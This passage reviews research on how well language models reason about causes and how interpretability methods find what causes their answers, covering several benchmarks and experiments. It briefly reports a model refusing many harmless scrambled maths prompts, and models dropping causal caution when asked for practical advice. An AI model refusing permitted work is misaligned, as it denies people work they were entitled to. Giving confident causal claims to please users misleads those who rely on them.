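The prompt required a one-word answer, which handicaps a model that can't work through the problem first. Most models had also scored near chance when CounterBench first appeared, and a method that guided them through repeated reasoning and backtracking improved their results significantly. But a one-word prompt does not explain why GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with extended reasoning. It is strange for a model to get 94.0% on one set of counterfactuals and score near chance on another. One possibility is that it gave nearly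 the same answer every time, perhaps because the answer key was based on a different meaning of "causes" than the one the model used. For example, "A causes B" may or may not mean that B can't happen without A. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers and independently checking the labels would help settle this. Until then, the CounterBench scores are weak evidence that models cannot reason about counterfactuals.

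Clarke and colleagues are right about the test, because an overall CLadder score of 80% or 85% is no evidence of formal causal reasoning when a random forest scores 86.8%. Their claim about the models is much less well supported, at least for models that reason at length. They suggest building generators whose patterns also hold in the real world, keeping the generator and its data private, or always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the public data. They doubt that the first is feasible. The comparison takes almost no work, and doing it for each question type, as in the table above, is much more informative than comparing only overall scores.

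### Checking the formula

Another way to make guessing harder is to grade the formula a model writes instead of its final "yes" or "no". Jin and three co-authors built a program that does this, DoVerifier, before Clarke and colleagues' critique appeared. Their paper, *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), mainly addresses the opposite error, in which a grader rejects a correct formula because it looks different from the reference answer.

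DoVerifier uses the rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Depending on the graph, one may add or drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, or add or drop an intervention. Back-door adjustment in the treatment example shows how the rules work. Splitting the patients by severity z gives

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

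Treatment does not affect severity, so P(z | do(x)) becomes P(z). Once severity is fixed, no confounding path remains between treatment and recovery, so P(Y | do(x), z) becomes P(Y | x, z). The result is the back-door adjustment formula, which contains no interventions.

DoVerifier applies every permitted rewriting to the model's expression, then to each result, until it reaches the reference expression or has no rewritings left to try. On CLadder questions, exact matching accepted 58% of the expressions from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and DoVerifier accepted 94%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 88% and 90%, so how often exact matching rejects an equivalent expression depends heavily on how a model writes its formulas.

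A random forest that compares two probabilities could not pass this kind of test, but a language model might, by memorising the usual formula for each of CLadder's ten question types. The verifier can also work from a graph that the model wrote, so a formula could be valid for that graph even though the graph is wrong. The verifier's formal definition covers single conditional probabilities, so as defined it could check the two replacements above but not the whole sum.

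### What the scores predict in practice

In response to Jin's complaint about chatbots that answer with a list of factors, Filan suggested that models might struggle with "diagnosing and fixing things in the messy real world", where remembering a list is not enough. Jin agreed, and her lab has since built a test much closer to that kind of work.

In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues give models a dataset, a description of it and a question, such as how education affects earnings. The model must choose a statistical method and the relevant variables, run the analysis and interpret the result. People who study longer may differ in other ways that also raise their pay, so the original education study used living near a four-year college as an instrument, meaning something that changes how long people study but affects earnings only through education.

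Averaged over four prompting methods, GPT-5-mini's F1 score for choosing the right method was 82.03 on textbook examples and 81.81 on synthetic data, but only 54.00 on real published studies. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.56 on the real studies. It identified the outcome variable 94.67% of the time, but the right control variables only 51.86%. The models often defaulted to ordinary regression, the most familiar method. CLadder would not reveal these weaknesses, because its stories supply the graph and the numbers. Filan's prediction was about right for these models.

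Newer models do much better. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generate new causal graphs, write a story around each one and produce data that the model must analyse with code. In some tasks, noisy measurements replace important variables. In others, the graph and data cannot determine the answer, and the model should decline to give one. On tasks marked right or wrong, including decisions to decline, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% in a realistic exam and 90.4% in a hard one. GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% and 69.0%, so its 94.7% on CLadder poorly predicted its performance on the harder analyses.

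Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the graph determined an effect when it did not, usually because the story contained an instrument. Counting this as an error is partly a matter of convention. Economists estimate effects with instruments, as in the education study, but they add assumptions that the graph does not contain, such as that the effect is the same for everyone. The models were also overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three-quarters of the misses the interval was centred on about the right value but was too narrow. Even GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam because of its poor intervals.

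CausalDS is also a generated test, so the comparison with a simple model that Clarke and colleagues proposed would be useful for it too. Future models could train on the grading data for its realistic exam, because the data is in its public repository.

Open-ended questions are harder to score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Half of the score depends on whether each causal link is explicit in the text, whether or not it is true, so the figure is not a share of correct answers.

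How people phrase a request also affects whether a model uses its causal skill. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models correlations that were too weak to support a causal claim. The models withheld a causal judgement in at least 91.7% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when prompted for practical advice. Asking them to reconsider in terms of causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge. All six scenarios concerned organisations adopting generative AI, and the rates may differ in medicine or public policy. But people who want advice rarely ask for a causal analysis, and a model that scores well on an explicitly causal exam may not offer one unprompted.

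## Finding what causes a model's answer

Corr2Cause and CLadder test a model with questions about causes. Jin also uses causal inference to find what causes a model's answers, whether or not the questions are about causes. A researcher changes one part of the question or one part of the network, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the answer changes. In her thesis, Jin calls experiments that change the question behavioural interpretability and those that change the network intrinsic interpretability.

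### An experiment on word problems

In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) experimented on problems such as how many trees Mark will have if he has 12 in his backyard and plants 13 more. The operands N are 12 and 13. The text T contains an operation O, here addition, and surface wording S that is irrelevant to the calculation, such as the mention of Mark and his backyard. The operation and operands determine the true result G, here 25. The model's answer is R.

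In their causal graph, arrows run from O and N to G, and from G to R. The model is never given G, so the arrow from G to R represents calculating it correctly. If the model reasons correctly, the operands affect its answer only through the true result. Other arrows run straight from N or S to R and represent shortcuts. A model might, for instance, favour certain answers because the number 100 appeared often in its training data.

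To separate the routes, Stolfo and colleagues make changes that alter the true result and changes that don't:

| What changes | Before | After | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands, same result | 12 trees plus 13 | 10 trees plus 15 | Stay at 25 |
| Operands, new result | 12 trees plus 13 | 12 trees plus 20 | Move from 25 to 32 |
| Story, same operation | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 6 ride tickets each for 17 friends | Stay at 102 |
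| Story and operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles | 23 pounds of shells, then 6 more | Move from 17 to 29 |

The total causal effect (TCE) of the operands includes every route from N to R. The direct causal effect (DCE) includes only the shortcut:

- TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with the new operands n′ drawn from P(N)
- DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N | G), so that the result stays the same

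P is the model's probability distribution over answers before the intervention do(N = n′), P′ is the distribution afterwards, and E is the average over problems. The simplest δ is 1 if the most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. In the experiment, the pairs used to measure the total effect always have different results, so a perfect reasoner would have a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0.

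A high total effect shows sensitivity, and a low direct effect shows robustness. A test of reasoning needs both, because a model that answers "10" to everything is perfectly robust and a model that guesses at random is very sensitive. The researchers choose the operands themselves, so nothing can confound the comparison, unlike in the hospital example.

### What the early models did

Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT-type models, from a reduced GPT-2 to GPT-3 Davinci-003. They used 437 templates with two operands, plus 307 with three operands for only the largest GPT-3 models. They generated 500 pairs of problems per template, but only 20 for GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX because of cost. All numbers were whole and no larger than 300.

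Most of the models without instruction training changed their answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The models looked better on another measure, the relative change in the probability of the correct answers. By that measure, the total effect of the operands was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J-6B and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX-20B. Ratios of small probabilities can be misleading. If the probability of "32" rises from 0.0001 to 0.05, it grows 500-fold, but the model will still usually answer something else.

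Davinci-003 was very different, with a gap between its total and direct effects of 84% for the operands and 76% for the text. Its direct effect for operands was 0.17, so its total effect must have been close to 1. But with three operands, the direct effect rose to 0.87, meaning it gave a different answer 87% of the time even though the correct answer had not changed.

The prompts ended with a phrase such as "the number of trees that he will have is", and the next token had to be the answer. Davinci-003 therefore had to do two operations without writing out any steps, so the result applies only to its immediate answers.

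Size explained only part of the differences. The gap for operands grew with size within the LLaMA family, but LLaMA 7B had a gap of 9.0%, compared with 5.2% for the much larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained to follow everyday instructions, had a gap of only 9.5%.

### What the effects can prove

The graph of correct reasoning is an assumption. Stolfo and colleagues propose it as a reasonable standard and don't claim to know how humans solve these problems. The graph determines which effects count as faults. For example, a pupil may know to multiply, correctly get 130 for 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each, and then make a mistake on 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each, where the answer is also 130. The framework would record a direct effect of the operands, just as it would for a pupil who was guessing from familiar numbers.

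*Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes a way to infer a model's causal structure from experiments instead of assuming which variables affect which. The experiments replace the model's written reasoning with randomised reasoning, and the causal structure is inferred from which effects are statistically significant. Researchers must still choose the variables beforehand, and they can miss a real effect if it is too small to detect.

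A second difficulty is that changing a story problem from addition to subtraction also changes some of its words. Stolfo and colleagues therefore compare the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the surface wording, which gives only a rough idea of how much the operation matters. Their surface change does not isolate the wording well either, because they replace the whole story, and multiplication may be harder to recognise in a story about a queue for a roller coaster than in one about an order of T-shirts.

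The right pattern of effects also doesn't prove that a model reasons. There are only 44,850 ways to add two positive whole numbers and get at most 300. A model that had memorised all of them, and could recognise an addition problem, would have a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that memorisation and comprehension can both produce correct answers without reasoning. The effects are better for ruling out reasoning than for establishing it, and even to rule it out, one has to exclude ordinary miscalculation.

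*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same logic to test whether models that answer without any written reasoning have memorised the answers. It compares small edits that change a question's meaning with paraphrases that preserve it.

### Altering whole benchmarks

*RE-IMAGINE* automates such changes. It turns a question into a short Python program, alters the program, runs it to get the new answer and translates the alteration back into English. The alterations fall into three levels, inspired by Pearl's ladder:

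1. "Observe" keeps the original question.
2. "Mutate" changes the numbers or adds irrelevant information.
3. "Imagine" adds a sentence that revises the problem, for example by supposing that somebody baked with a different number of eggs.

Most models scored about 95% on the original questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Changing only the numbers lowered nearly all of their scores by around 10%, although the steps were the same. A manual check found that 3.33% of the questions with new numbers were invalid, so faulty questions may account for up to a third of that drop. Adding revisions to the problems lowered scores more. Models did worse on revised problems with three steps than on original problems with seven, so extra length can't be the main reason. On CLadder, a counterfactual revision lowered scores by about 20%.

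The researchers see these drops as a sign that models partly rely on recall. That is plausible for the new numbers, but the revisions also test a separate skill, following a statement that contradicts an earlier one. A test on program loops gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers inserted irrelevant variables, and models did worse when the new variables had names like the original ones than when their names included "junk". Since only the names differed, they must have affected the answers.

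The most capable model in the main experiments was o1-preview, from September 2024. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on competition mathematics. They object that changing the numbers confuses errors of logic with errors of arithmetic, so they kept the mathematics the same and altered only how the text was written, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo each change, except for simple double negatives. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts. Some open-weight models lost about half their accuracy.

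Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary formatting. But a model has to decode a scrambled problem before it can start on the mathematics, and all the models did fairly well when the disguise only replaced words. The large losses may therefore reflect trouble with rearranged text more than trouble with reasoning. A further experiment avoids this difficulty by having the models solve several ordinary, unrelated problems in a row. The open models became less accurate on the last problem. Only what came before it had changed, so the earlier work must have interfered.

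Repeated runs matter too, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models groups of four closely related easy questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The drop may not be due to the wording, since a model that errs at random 3% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 88.5% of the time. To attribute a changed answer to a changed question, researchers have to show that answers change more often when the question changes than when it stays the same.

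### Intervening on the reasoning itself

Researchers can also alter the steps a reasoning model writes out. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong reasoning at various points in models' solutions to mathematics problems. QwQ-32B had a robustness score of about 0.99 wherever they inserted the error.

A model may get such a score because it noticed the error and corrected it, or because its answer never depended on the written working. A stable answer is reassuring only in the first case. The Corr2Cause experiment that swapped in a different causal graph is more informative, because the answer was supposed to change and usually did.

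*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) examines a model's internal states to test whether its answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers run the model on a question with and without written reasoning. In the run with reasoning, they then replace the internal states at the positions of the written reasoning with states from the other run. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should become less probable. As a control, they replace the same number of states at randomly chosen other positions, since any such disruption might lower the probability a little.

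### Causes in a deterministic system

Filan asked Jin how causal methods could work inside a neural network. As he remembered it, causal inference depends on randomness, because one draws the causal graph by checking which variables correlate. In a deterministic system, he said, everything is in some sense perfectly correlated.

Jin answered with an analogy to neuroscience. Recording which neurons are active while someone performs a task gives only a correlation. Causal evidence has usually come from patients with brain damage, whose lost abilities show what the damaged region did. In a language model, however, researchers can intervene on any neuron.

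The reply is right, but it answers only part of Filan's worry. Suppose that three units in a network always have the same value because the second copies the first and the third copies the second. A researcher could not work out the order from records of their activity, and the PC algorithm would fail because it needs independences that such data cannot supply. But if the researcher sets the second unit to a new value, the third will change and the first won't. Determinism is therefore a problem for discovering causes by observation, but hardly a problem when researchers can intervene. It even helps them, because any difference between two otherwise identical runs must come from the intervention.

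Jin described three kinds of causal work on the inside of models:

- Ablation sets a neuron, or another internal value, to a chosen level and records what happens.
- Mediation analysis switches a component between its normal state and its state under an intervention, to find out which part does the work. The experiment with inserted states is an example.
- Causal abstraction matches a group of neurons to a function in a simpler program.

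Causal abstraction can test the hypothesis that a model adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. If it does, some group of neurons should hold the intermediate sum 5 on 2 + 3 + 4, and the same group should hold 11 on 5 + 6 + 1. Copying the group's state from the second run into the first should then change the first answer to 11 + 4 = 15, which is wrong for both problems. A model that had memorised whole answers would have no such intermediate sum, so this test could detect memorisation that the word-problem experiment would miss.

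Jin said that earlier work of this kind started from a hypothesised program and searched for neurons that matched it. Newer work starts from the neurons instead, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find simpler units in a model's activity.

### Recall against context

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". In GPT-2 small, copying beat recall in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

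To see where this happened, they calculated which word the network's internal state favoured after each layer, a method called logit inspection. This method only observes the network, so they then intervened on its attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Two heads provided about 70% of the total push towards the fact. Surprisingly, both mainly read the word "Google" and lowered its score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple".

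Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five. This changed two of the 33,264 attention values, and the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%. These are best-case figures, because they chose the multiplier that worked best of the four they tried. But such a large effect from so few values is strong evidence that the heads matter for these prompts.

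*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in both models but showed that they were narrow. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Even in GPT-2, boosting the two heads worked well mainly for prompts about cars, computers and the internet. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of those mentioned a product whose name contains the answer, such as the Nintendo DS Lite.

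The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the two heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the factual answer about half the time without any change to its internals. When they also boosted the heads, GPT-2 gave the factual answer to 94% of the prompts that still got one of the two expected answers. But more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts now got some other word, which would be expected if the heads suppress copying but don't help the model recall the fact.
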